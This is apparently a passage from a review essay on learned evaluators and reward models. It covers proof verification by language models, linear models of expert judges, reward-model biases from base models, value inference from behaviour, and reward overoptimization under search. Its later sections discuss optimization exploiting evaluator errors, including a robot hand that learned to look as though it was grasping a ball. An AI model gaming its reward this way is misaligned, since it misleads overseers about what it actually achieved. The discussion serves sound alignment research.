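Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, tested a system that rewrites an answer as a series of steps and asks language models to certify it or decline. On a set of hard science questions, certification raised the share of answers that matched the key by 31 percentage points, but the system answered on only 35% of attempts. They then compared certification with a simpler method that used the same amount of model output to generate more answers and select among them by agreement. Certified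 answers matched the key 87.6% of the time, and answers selected by agreement matched it 82.9% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to 18.5 points, so the experiment doesn't show that checking was better than generating more answers.

Other language models, used as auditors, accepted only 61.0% to 67.6% of the certified chains of reasoning. Some of the reasoning may have been bad even where the answer was right, or the auditors may have been poor judges. Gupta and colleagues found that pairs of auditors agreed about as often as chance would predict, so their verdicts can't show which explanation is correct.

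In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had the same models write proofs for 245 problems from university courses, doctoral exams and similar sources, and judge 888 proofs that experts had already marked. The table shows four of the eleven results.

| Model | Undergraduate problems proved | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 64.5% | 78.9% | 73.3% |
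| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 96.4% | 37.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 78.1% | 70.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5% | 95.2% | 38.7% |

A judge that accepted everything would score 100% on valid proofs and 0% on invalid ones, and two of these models came close to that. Claude Opus 4.8 proved almost three times as many undergraduate problems as gpt-oss-120b, but the two judged proofs about equally well. When the models also had to identify the right errors, the average rejection rate for invalid proofs fell by another 12.3 points, so the models had sometimes rejected invalid proofs for the wrong reasons.

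The difference between the two columns does not measure how much easier judging is than producing, because guessing would get a judge half of the verdicts right but would almost never produce a proof. Kong and colleagues also left out proofs that were trivial to judge, which makes judging look harder than it would on an ordinary sample. The results do show that skill at producing proofs is a poor predictor of skill at judging them.

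*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for the defender. It compares four smaller open models with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on olympiad proofs that people had graded. Accuracy, averaged over valid and invalid proofs, ranged from 76.6% for the weakest small model, Qwen3.5-35B, to 87.7% for Gemini. However, the small models changed their verdicts more often when asked again about the same proof.

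Small models often failed by copying a faulty step and approving it, or by silently filling a gap in the proof. Naik and colleagues made use of the second habit by telling the model to repair the proof, and to mark it wrong if the repair was more than trivial. Combining this kind of instruction with others raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 75.5% to 85.2% on one set of proofs, close to the larger models' scores. This supports the idea that an evaluator can be simpler than the producer, but the small model did not have to come up with the instructions itself. The researchers used another AI system, Claude Code, to find them.

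A yes-or-no verdict may also be easier to get right than a score. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) argues that a model can often tell whether a proof is correct, but can't tell how close a flawed proof is to being correct. A promising new idea may lower a proof's grade by exposing new difficulties, even though the idea is progress. An agent that chooses under uncertainty needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, so evidence about yes-or-no verdicts doesn't show that the evaluator's full task is easy.

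The difficulty of judging an outcome also depends on who or what produced it. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had 15 models judge answers from 15 models and found that errors by stronger producers were harder to detect. Strong models tended to carry an early mistake through consistently, which made a wrong answer look well reasoned. This suggests that a simple evaluator may miss errors when it is attached to a powerful search, which will find outcomes that nobody has judged before.

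### Facts, routes and taste

Judging is more clearly easier than producing when it only requires recognising something. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained models on 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to confirm the facts before they could produce them. When the models were then trained on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce the original ones sooner than the ability to confirm them.

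They found a similar gap in GPT-5.4, which gave the right score for basketball games from around 2013 only 50% of the time, but accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. If Alice proposes the right score and Bob a wrong one, and the two verdicts are independent, the model accepts only Alice's score in 0.80 × 0.88 = 70% of cases and only Bob's in 0.20 × 0.12 = 2.4%. In the rest, it accepts both or neither.

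When Davidson and colleagues trained the models on a changed version of a fact, the models began to produce the new answer. But when judging answers, they often still confirmed the old one as well as the new one. An evaluator with the same fault could accept both an outdated standard and the one that replaced it.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives the clearest case of judging without producing. The researchers trained a small model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. It learned to tell correct routes from incorrect ones accurately, but didn't generate a single correct route. They also proved that a model of this kind can become an accurate judge while the probability it assigns to correct answers grows by at most a constant factor, so a probability that starts at one in a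 billion can remain tiny.

Some results support the principle less. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models verified and generated answers about equally well on two standard sets of questions, and that smaller models were worse at verifying. The verification test was strict, because a model got credit only if it accepted the correct option and rejected every wrong one.

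Flourishing is more like taste than like routes or basketball scores, since people can often recognise good writing without being able to say what makes it good. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write as someone from 1831–1930 would have, for instance as an Indian nationalist historian discussing British education policy in 1922. The best model scored 71.7, on a scale where real passages from the period average 90. Each model then had to choose between its own weak answers and real passages. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, chose the real passage 71% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

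Choosing between two passages is easier than judging one alone, as Underwood and colleagues found in earlier work with human readers. More importantly, the real passages came from books, letters and newspapers of the time, so the researchers did not have to invent a standard. There is no similar archive of future cities that everyone agrees are flourishing.

Their result conflicts with *The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023), which proposed that models, unlike people, can generate impressive work without a matching ability to understand it. Experiments on language and images supported this, though the results varied with the task. Underwood and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may have changed the balance between generating and understanding, or that writing in a historical style may be unusually easy to criticise and hard to do. The evidence doesn't yet distinguish between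 these explanations.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) tested three abilities separately by measuring the average quality of a model's answers, the quality of the answer it chose from several, and the quality of the answer chosen using its written criticisms. On three simple tasks, including addition and putting words in alphabetical order, choosing by criticism worked better than letting the model choose directly. They attribute this to the help the model got from a person, who checked whether each criticism was valid.

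Leike reports that people also found more flaws in summaries when they could read criticisms written by a model, though the effect was modest. He hopes that machines will eventually do all the intellectual work of evaluation, leaving people free to express their preferences, which he says is very hard in complex situations. People would then have much less computation to do, but they would still be part of the evaluator and supply its values.

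## Evaluators learned from human judgments

People can supply an evaluator's values in advance by judging examples and having a computer find a scoring rule that fits their judgments. Nobody has to write down the standard, and the people judging may be unable to state it. If this works for flourishing, the agent built from parts needs only enough judged cases, not a questionnaire or a philosopher's definition.

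### Models of expert judges

Psychologists tried this with very simple rules decades before anyone trained a language model. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used ratings from 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. Each psychologist saw only the patients' scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire, and rated 861 patients from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg then computed the 11 weights that best reproduced that person's ratings:

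predicted rating = constant + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₁x₁₁

Here x₁ to x₁₁ are a patient's scores and w₁ to w₁₁ are the weights. Goldberg used the patients' actual diagnoses only to compare the psychologist's accuracy with the formula's, not to set the weights. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula's correlated 0.31. The formula was more accurate than the psychologist it came from in 25 of the 29 cases. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

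A formula fitted to a psychologist's ratings can be more accurate than the psychologist because people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same profile differently on another day, whereas the formula always applies the same weights. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists also removes much of this inconsistency, and the averaged ratings had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses. A formula fitted to the averages did slightly worse, at 0.33, presumably because there was little inconsistency left to remove.

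An evaluator that predicts one person's verdicts imperfectly can therefore be closer to the truth than that person, provided that the part of the verdicts it fails to predict is random error. It can't correct a mistake that the person makes every time. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning that if judges share a misconception about how much a piece of information matters, a model of their judgments will reproduce the resulting error.

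The weights matter less than Goldberg's result suggests. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), compares models of judges with formulas that used randomly generated weights. The random formulas kept only the direction of each variable's effect, so a higher test score, for example, always counted in a student's favour. The table gives their correlations with the true outcome.

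| Task | Typical judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling psychosis from neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Predicting graduate students' grades (judges from Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Predicting the same grades (judges from Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Predicting how faculty would later rate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

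Models of the judges did about as well as random weights or worse, and equal weights beat both. Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing which information to look at and bad at combining it. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded a set of features and then rated the overall severity. Their severity ratings did not predict survival time, but a formula using the recorded features did.

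If Dawes is right, a simple formula can combine the variables, which helps the defender of the agent built from parts. But someone still has to choose the variables and decide whether higher or lower values of each are better, and for flourishing both choices are value judgments. Dawes also says that these formulas work well when a higher value on each variable predicts a better result whatever the values of the others. This is roughly true of test scores and grades but not of kindness, as in Kirchin's example of the child and the chocolate.

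*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies of this method. The model of the judge did better than the judge on 42 of 52 tasks, with an average gain in correlation of 0.07. The gain was 0.08 where an objective event, such as a bankruptcy, settled who was right, and 0.03 where the standard was another person's judgment. Only four tasks used another person's judgment as the standard, and the 95% interval for their gain runs from −0.19 to 0.25. The method's record therefore provides little evidence about goals like flourishing, for which no later event reveals the right answer.

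### Reward models

AI developers now use the same idea on a much larger scale. They show people two responses to a prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model to return scores that fit the choices. The usual formula, which Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, traces to work by Bradley and Terry in 1952, turns two scores into the probability that a person will choose one response over the other:

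P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two responses. If they are 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1, and the model predicts that the person will choose a with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if they chose a and 1.31 if they chose b. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty over many thousands of comparisons.

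Only the difference between scores affects the probability, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 0.73. The difference measures how reliably people choose one item over the other, not how much better it is. Suppose 99% of people prefer waiting nine minutes for a bus to waiting ten. The best-fitting difference is ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. If people split 60 to 40 over two futures for their city, the best-fitting difference is only 0.41, even if both sides think a great deal is at stake. A designer who used these scores to weigh uncertain outcomes would therefore be treating how much people agree as a measure of how much an outcome matters.

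Unlike Goldberg's formulas, a reward model is also not given a list of 11 variables. Developers usually start from a language model already trained on a large body of text, and further training determines which of its internal features affect the score. People therefore don't choose the variables, a task Dawes thought they were good at. The scores depend instead on what the language model learned from text and on what people's comparisons happen to reveal.

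### When judges agree and when they don't

For some goals, the labels need not contain any value judgment, because a physical test can supply them. In a study that Dawes discusses, loan officers predicted which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, and they classified 74% of the firms correctly. A rule based only on the ratio of assets to liabilities classified 80% correctly. Researchers who have a record of bankruptcies can fit a rule to it without using the loan officers' judgments. Similarly, if the goal is to make paperclips, anyone can supply the labels by counting the paperclips.

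Other goals have no physical test, but people apply the concepts involved in nearly the same way. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen et al., 2025) uses descriptions of imaginary AI products, each meant to express a particular value, such as avoiding harm, and a particular style, such as formal language. Given the combinations of value and style that a pair of products expressed, participants matched products to combinations correctly in 98% of 210 trials. In another 200 trials, participants were told which of two values a user cared about more, and in 91% of cases they predicted that the user would choose the product expressing that value. Labeling products this way requires understanding what harm is, but different people would give nearly the same labels.

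Reward models do well on material of this kind. Elle notes that the best ones exceed 95% accuracy on RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark of response pairs in which one response counts as better. She warns that developers may have tuned their models to such benchmarks, and that a model can score well by relying on features that merely correlate with good responses.

A reward model's accuracy is hard to interpret when raters disagree. If 55% of raters think the city of demanding work is better than the city of comfortable solitude, the model can agree with at most 55% of their verdicts, because it ranks the two cities the same way every time. An accuracy of 55% would then reflect the raters' disagreement rather than a fault in the model.

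Elle therefore compared distributions of opinion instead. She gave seven open reward models multiple-choice questions on subjects such as politics and personal relationships, and converted each model's scores for the possible answers into percentages. She then measured how closely these matched the answers of various groups of people, from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match). On one dataset, the model closest to respondents as a whole scored 0.930 and the furthest scored 0.732, so the choice of reward model made a large difference.

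The models were more alike in whose opinions they matched best. When demographic groups were ranked by how well each model matched their opinions on a set of American survey questions, the average correlation between the models' rankings was 0.67. The models came closest to the opinions of people from the American South with less formal education, and were further from those of some religious groups and people with more extreme political views. Prompting a model to represent a particular group was not enough to remove these differences. All seven models were several years old by 2026. Newer ones may match different groups, but that would raise the same question of whose judgments the evaluator should follow.

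Even a perfect match would not settle that question for an agent. If a reward model's scores matched a 55–45 split, a search that keeps the highest-scoring option would choose the majority's city every time, so the 45% would affect the scores but not the decision.

Dawes describes a 1974 dispute in which the Denver police wanted a new kind of bullet and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Two researchers asked the policymakers what mattered to them, and they named stopping an armed person from firing back, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders. Ballistics experts rated the bullets on each point. The policymakers could not agree on how to weigh the three considerations, so the researchers weighted them equally, and everyone accepted the bullet that scored highest. Rating the bullets required expertise but no view about policing, whereas weighting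 the considerations equally was a value judgment. The researchers had to propose it because the policymakers' judgments contained no agreed weights for a model to learn.

### What behaviour reveals about values

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot determine what people value, so a designer who wants to infer their values instead of asking for judgments needs more than observations of how they live. The paper also argues that a preference for simple explanations doesn't help. Because people make mistakes, what someone does depends both on what she values and on how well she pursues it, and an observer sees only the combined result.

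In the paper's notation, a policy π specifies what a person does in every situation, a reward function R gives a score to each action in each situation, and a planner p turns a reward function into a policy. An account of the person is a pair (p, R), and it fits her behaviour if

p(R) = π

Suppose that every evening Dana either has a drink or doesn't, so only two policies are possible. She drinks, and at least four accounts fit that behavior.

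| What Dana values | Score for drinking | Score for not drinking | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes drinking | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher score | Drinks |
| She hates drinking | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lower score | Drinks |
| She doesn't care | 0 | 0 | Drinks, whatever the scores are | Drinks |
| She wants to stop | 0 | 1 | Takes the higher score, except when she is tired in the evening | Drinks |

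If Dana had followed the other policy and stayed sober, swapping the two actions in the table would give four explanations for her sobriety. She might like being sober, or she might want to drink and lose her nerve every evening. So neither policy rules out any of the values. Watching her in more situations doesn't solve the problem. If she never drinks in the morning, perhaps she is less tired then, or perhaps she likes drinking only in the evening. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume an observer who knows what she would do in every situation.

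When theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any account that fits Dana's behaviour can be used to work out what she does, so it can't be much shorter than a description of her behaviour. The first three accounts in the table add hardly anything to that description, so they are close to the shortest possible. One amounts to "whatever she does is what she wants", and another to "she does this regardless of what she wants".

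The account that her friends would believe is probably longer, because it must also specify which of her actions are mistakes and how bad they are. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of people who will pay more for something after thinking about an irrelevant high number. The effect is larger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of people's values would have to specify its size in each case. The paper argues that the believable account is longer but does not prove it. Its claims about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the believable account is very short.

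The result about reversed values shows that simplicity cannot distinguish someone who wants her children to thrive from someone who wants them to suffer but always fails to make that happen. If an account fits a person's behaviour, reversing all the values in it, and also how the person responds to them, produces a new account that predicts exactly the same behaviour and is hardly any longer.

People still judge one another's values all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share "normative assumptions" about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and argue that we could not have learned these from observation alone. Nobody seriously considers that Dana might be trying to make her own life worse, but we rule this out by assumption rather than from her behaviour.

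### How far ratings help

Asking people for explicit ratings supplies one of these assumptions. If Dana says that a sober life would be better for her, a designer can assume she means it. Her answer is also behaviour, though, and someone with reversed values who always said the opposite of what she thought would give the same answer. The formula for reward models rules this out because it is based on the assumption that people are more likely to choose the response they value more. That assumption is reasonable, and under it the first three accounts are no longer serious rivals to the fourth when Dana consistently says she wants to stop.

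However, the formula treats all mistakes as random, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's mistakes are often systematic. If raters tend to choose the more confident of two answers even when it is wrong, the reward model will score confident answers higher, as though the raters valued confidence. To correct for this, a designer would have to decide that the raters were making a mistake, which requires a view about what they really value.

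Asking people about their mistakes helps only to some extent. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people assessed their own values differently when the order of the questions changed, and in which some participants changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. Americans and Indians also differed systematically in how they assessed the same behaviour. Evaluators trained on these different answers would give different results.

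An evaluator needs to separate raters' values from their mistakes when designers want it to be right about flourishing in cases where the raters are wrong. If it only has to predict what raters will say, it doesn't need that separation, and the impossibility result doesn't affect it. It could then be as accurate at predicting people's verdicts as Barnett hoped language models would be.

### Deep values and surface preferences

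A rater's choices can also fit several descriptions of what they care about, even if they make no mistakes. Ashkinaze and colleagues give the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain the options. By coincidence, all of these doctors specialise in family medicine. A system that learned from the patient's choices might recommend other doctors who explain things well, or family doctors who don't.

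The researchers built their benchmark around this ambiguity. In each trial, a language model read 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user between two AI products. The products differed in both what the researchers call a deep value, such as justice or loyalty to tradition, and a shallow preference, such as formal or informal language. The two always went together in these choices. For example, the user might always choose a product that avoided harm and used formal language over one that promoted justice and used informal language.

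The test question then separated the value from the style. The model had to predict whether the same user would choose a product that avoided harm but used informal language, or one that promoted justice but used formal language. The score was the fraction of times the model chose the product with the user's earlier value, so 1 means it always followed the value, 0 means it always followed the style, and guessing would give 0.5.

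The nine models averaged 0.30. The researchers also tried asking the models to reason step by step and telling them explicitly to follow the deeper value.

| Model | Basic question | With step-by-step reasoning | With an instruction to follow the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
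| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

Every model scored below 0.5, even with the instruction. Giving the models 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference, which is unsurprising because each new example fitted both descriptions equally well. The smaller model did better in three of the five comparisons between two models from the same family. The models followed some values more than others, averaging 0.51 for tradition and 0.42 for universalism. Reasoning step by step lowered the overall average to 0.25, apparently because the models' reasoning often mentioned the products' style.

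A low score doesn't clearly show that a model made a mistake. The user's choices gave no evidence that the value mattered more than the style, and some people do care more about how a product addresses them than about its approach to justice. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that the value-based prediction is not always the reasonable one. The results with explicit instructions are stronger evidence of error, because the instructions left no doubt about which answer the researchers wanted. The models did well when the researchers told them which values the products expressed, so they seem to have had trouble inferring the value behind the user's choices. The participants who scored 91% had also been told the user's value, so their score doesn't show how well people do the same task.

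The experiment tested general-purpose language models reading examples in a prompt, not reward models trained on large sets of comparisons, and developers have since released much stronger systems. It also made the value and the style coincide perfectly, which would rarely happen in real data. Still, it illustrates a problem that can't be detected by measuring accuracy on familiar cases. Two evaluators could agree on every past choice and still disagree about the first outcome that has the value or the style but not both. Hare's anthropologist faced the same problem when the new dance arrived.

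### Values from the base model

When people's comparisons fit several scoring rules, the language model that developers start from can affect which rule the reward model learns. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading open reward models, some based on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. They had each one score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

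Some of the same researchers had earlier compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same human comparisons. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom". The new study used 54 versions of the question and lists of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. "Agency" words concern individual goals, such as success and ability, and "communion" words concern relationships, such as family and friendship. Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever, as would be expected if the models differed in what they treated as good.

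The differences were of medium size. Both families gave high scores to communion words, such as "love" and "friendship", and differed mainly in their scores for agency words, such as "freedom" and "opportunity". On average, the ten highest-scoring answers from the Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words. Those from the Llama-based models included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

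Christian and colleagues then examined the language models from which reward models are built. They found the same difference in the probabilities that a Gemma model and a Llama model assigned to the words, both in versions trained to follow instructions and in versions that had learned only from text. In all 21 pairings of models from the two families, the Llama model gave "Freedom" a higher probability relative to "Love" than the Gemma model did, and the gap generally grew with model size. When the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical data, the difference appeared again. They describe it as surprisingly durable as they varied the source and amount of the data.

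The study shows that a reward model's values don't come only from human comparisons. Two teams could collect the same verdicts from the same people and, without intending to, get evaluators that lean in different directions. But the study used one-word answers, which are very different from judgments about whole lives, and it doesn't show how much these differences would affect a choice between two detailed plans for a city.

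Elle's results are harder to trace to a source. She also tested the seven reward models for stereotypes. One question asked who had probably planted a bomb, given a description that mentioned a Christian and a Muslim but no evidence against either. The models showed stereotypes, though not all the same ones. These could have come from the base model's training text, from the raters, or from how the developers selected the comparisons.

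### Where the value judgments enter

Learned evaluators give the defender of the agent built from parts a good reply to the claim that someone must be able to state a standard before a machine can apply it. The training procedure is also largely indifferent to the goal. Suppose that someone reverses every label, so that each response people rejected now counts as the preferred one. The formula for reward models gives

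P(b preferred to a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(b) − r(a))))

which is what one gets by replacing every score r with −r in the formula for preferring a to b. The reversed scores therefore fit the reversed labels exactly as well as the original scores fitted the original labels. A group that admired cruelty could use the same procedure as a group that hated it. The findings about base models suggest that the procedure isn't perfectly neutral in practice, since a language model may start closer to one standard than to another. But starting closer to one standard would at most make another harder to learn, and the orthogonality thesis doesn't require every goal to be equally easy to install.

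The critic can reply that the procedure looks neutral only because people already made the value judgments. Each label records that someone compared two things and found one better, using what they knew and felt about what was at stake. On this view, a reward model doesn't show that a mechanism can replace judgment, because without those people the procedure would have nothing to fit.

The comparison with a recording seems right about where the standard comes from, but it doesn't establish that the finished evaluator needs a person's values. As with a fixed questionnaire, the people who supplied the judgments are no longer needed once the evaluator exists. But a recording only repeats the concert, while an evaluator has to score outcomes that no rater has seen, and the critic's argument is strongest for those outcomes. If the evaluator scores them in a way the raters would endorse, the judgment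 in the labels was enough. If its scores depend on a surface feature or a bias of its base model, someone with judgment has to notice and provide more labels.

Researchers who train such systems are often unclear about which of these they want the labels to capture. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define "values". The papers relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in for values. Ahmed and colleagues think this may reduce complex, culturally specific ideas to choices between two options. A developer can predict which of two answers people will choose without deciding whether the choice expresses a value, a habit or a liking for formal language. But it is then unclear what the scores measure when those conflict.

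Ahmed and colleagues observe that researchers are replacing human raters with artificial data and language models that act as judges. This makes labels cheaper, and a model may apply a standard more consistently than a tired person, as Goldberg's formulas did. The value judgments then come from the text and earlier ratings that shaped the judging model. Ahmed and colleagues worry that this could close off other ways for people to contest the values that AI systems apply. A developer who doubts a human rater's verdict can at least ask her why she gave it, and may learn that she was choosing the more polite answer.

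## How learned evaluators fare on outcomes picked by search

Researchers usually measure a learned evaluator's accuracy on a sample of ordinary cases. But an agent picks the outcome that scores highest, so its success depends on how good that outcome is. An evaluator can be accurate about nearly everything in the sample and still badly overrate the outcome the agent picks.

### Selecting for error

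An outcome can get a high score because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it, so picking the highest score favours both good outcomes and overrated ones. Suppose each outcome's true value and the evaluator's error are independent standard normal variables (bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The score is their sum, and the search picks the best-scoring of 1,000 outcomes.

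The largest of 1,000 standard normal variables is about 3.24 on average. The sum of two such variables has a standard deviation of √2, so the winner's expected score is 3.24 × √2, or about 4.6. Value and error have equal variance, so on average each accounts for half of the winning score, and the winner's expected true value is about 2.3.

| Outcomes searched | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value | Expected true value of the best outcome |
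|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

A longer search increases the gap between score and value, but it also finds better outcomes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal variables. When both averages are zero, the expected true value of an outcome with score *s* is

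*s* × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

If the errors had nine times the variance of the true values, the highest-scoring of 1,000 outcomes would score about 10.2, but its true value would be only about 1.0.

Decision analysts know this effect from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). It appears even when estimates are right on average. If several options are all worth zero, the highest estimate will probably still be above zero. According to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by an average of about 0.85 standard deviations with three options and about 2 with thirty. *The optimizer's curse* (2026) points out that choosing the option with the highest estimate may still be the right decision, even though it is a mistake to believe the estimate.

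Averaging the scores of several evaluators reduces the problem if they make different mistakes. With four evaluators whose errors are independent, the winner's expected true value in the example rises from 2.3 to 2.9. If half of the error variance is common to all of them, it rises only to about 2.5, and adding more evaluators could never raise it above 2.65. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes this remedy for reward models. Reward models often share mistakes, which limits the benefit, because developers build them from the same few language models and train them on comparisons by people with the same blind spots.

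### Errors with heavy tails

The example depends on the bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. A score of 4.6 is about 200 times more likely to come from a value of 2.3 and an error of 2.3 than from an average outcome and an error of 4.6. High scores are therefore good evidence of value.

Suppose instead that the chance of an error larger than *x* is 1/*x*² for any *x* above 1. The largest of 1,000 such errors is typically about 38, and the largest of a million is about 1,200. True values still follow a bell curve and hardly ever exceed 5. The search therefore usually picks the outcome with the largest error, and that outcome's true value is likely to be about average, because the errors don't depend on true value. Even a search through a million cities would do hardly better than picking one at random.

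Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the error is independent of the true value and its tail is heavy enough compared with the value's, the expected value of outcomes above a score threshold falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the independent error is sufficiently light-tailed and true value has no upper limit, the expected value grows without limit.

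Their main result is that a common safeguard can fail when scoring errors are heavy-tailed. Developers who train a language model to get high scores often penalise it for moving away from its original behaviour. The penalty is based on KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the original and trained models give to the same answers. With heavy-tailed errors, the trained model could behave almost exactly as before but very occasionally give an answer with an enormous mistaken score. Its average score could then be arbitrarily high, with hardly any KL divergence and no improvement in true value.

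Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models and mostly didn't find them. Scores for ordinary text roughly followed a bell curve, and a search for adversarial text found only modest scores. One test on random text was ambiguous, and they couldn't search every possible text, but the evidence suggests that these models were not vulnerable to the most extreme version of the problem.

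Even light-tailed errors can make a search return poor outcomes if the errors depend on an outcome's true value. Suppose an evaluator makes large errors about mediocre outcomes, those with true values between −1 and 1, and none about others. The highest scores will then go mostly to overrated mediocre outcomes, so a very long search will nearly always return one. In experiments, true value falls under strong optimisation. Independent light-tailed errors would not cause this fall, and Kwa and colleagues think some dependence of this kind explains it.

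### The gold-model experiments

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI ran the best-known of these experiments. Human ratings were too expensive to collect for every answer, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of this "gold" model's comparisons between pairs of answers. They then selected answers using a smaller model's scores and scored those answers with the gold model.

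They selected answers in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers and the small reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes to produce answers that score higher. With both methods the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The curves that fitted the gold score were

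Best-of-*n*: R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: R(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α reflects the early gains from selection, β reflects how quickly further selection undoes them, and both differ between the two methods. For best-of-*n* sampling, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, and the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at *d* = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, and the gold score falls back to its starting value at about 200 billion. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

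Larger reward models did better, mainly because β fell steadily as they grew. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using a larger language model to write the answers did not make the decline start noticeably sooner, but the experiment covered only two sizes.

The simplest way to avoid the decline is to stop early. In this experiment, a penalty on KL divergence had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, and did not raise the score at a given distance. Another remedy is to collect fresh ratings of the selected answers and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues predict that dividing the same distance into *k* such rounds would add β*d* log *k* to the final gold score under reinforcement learning, assuming α and β stay the same in each round. Because α would be unchanged, this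 would not remove the ordinary selection for error in the worked case.

A gold model makes "true value" easy to measure but leaves out any mistakes in the human ratings. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. A reward model that matched the raters perfectly would have given that behavior a high score.

### Whether newer evaluators do better

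The same pattern appears with much newer models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the largest achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

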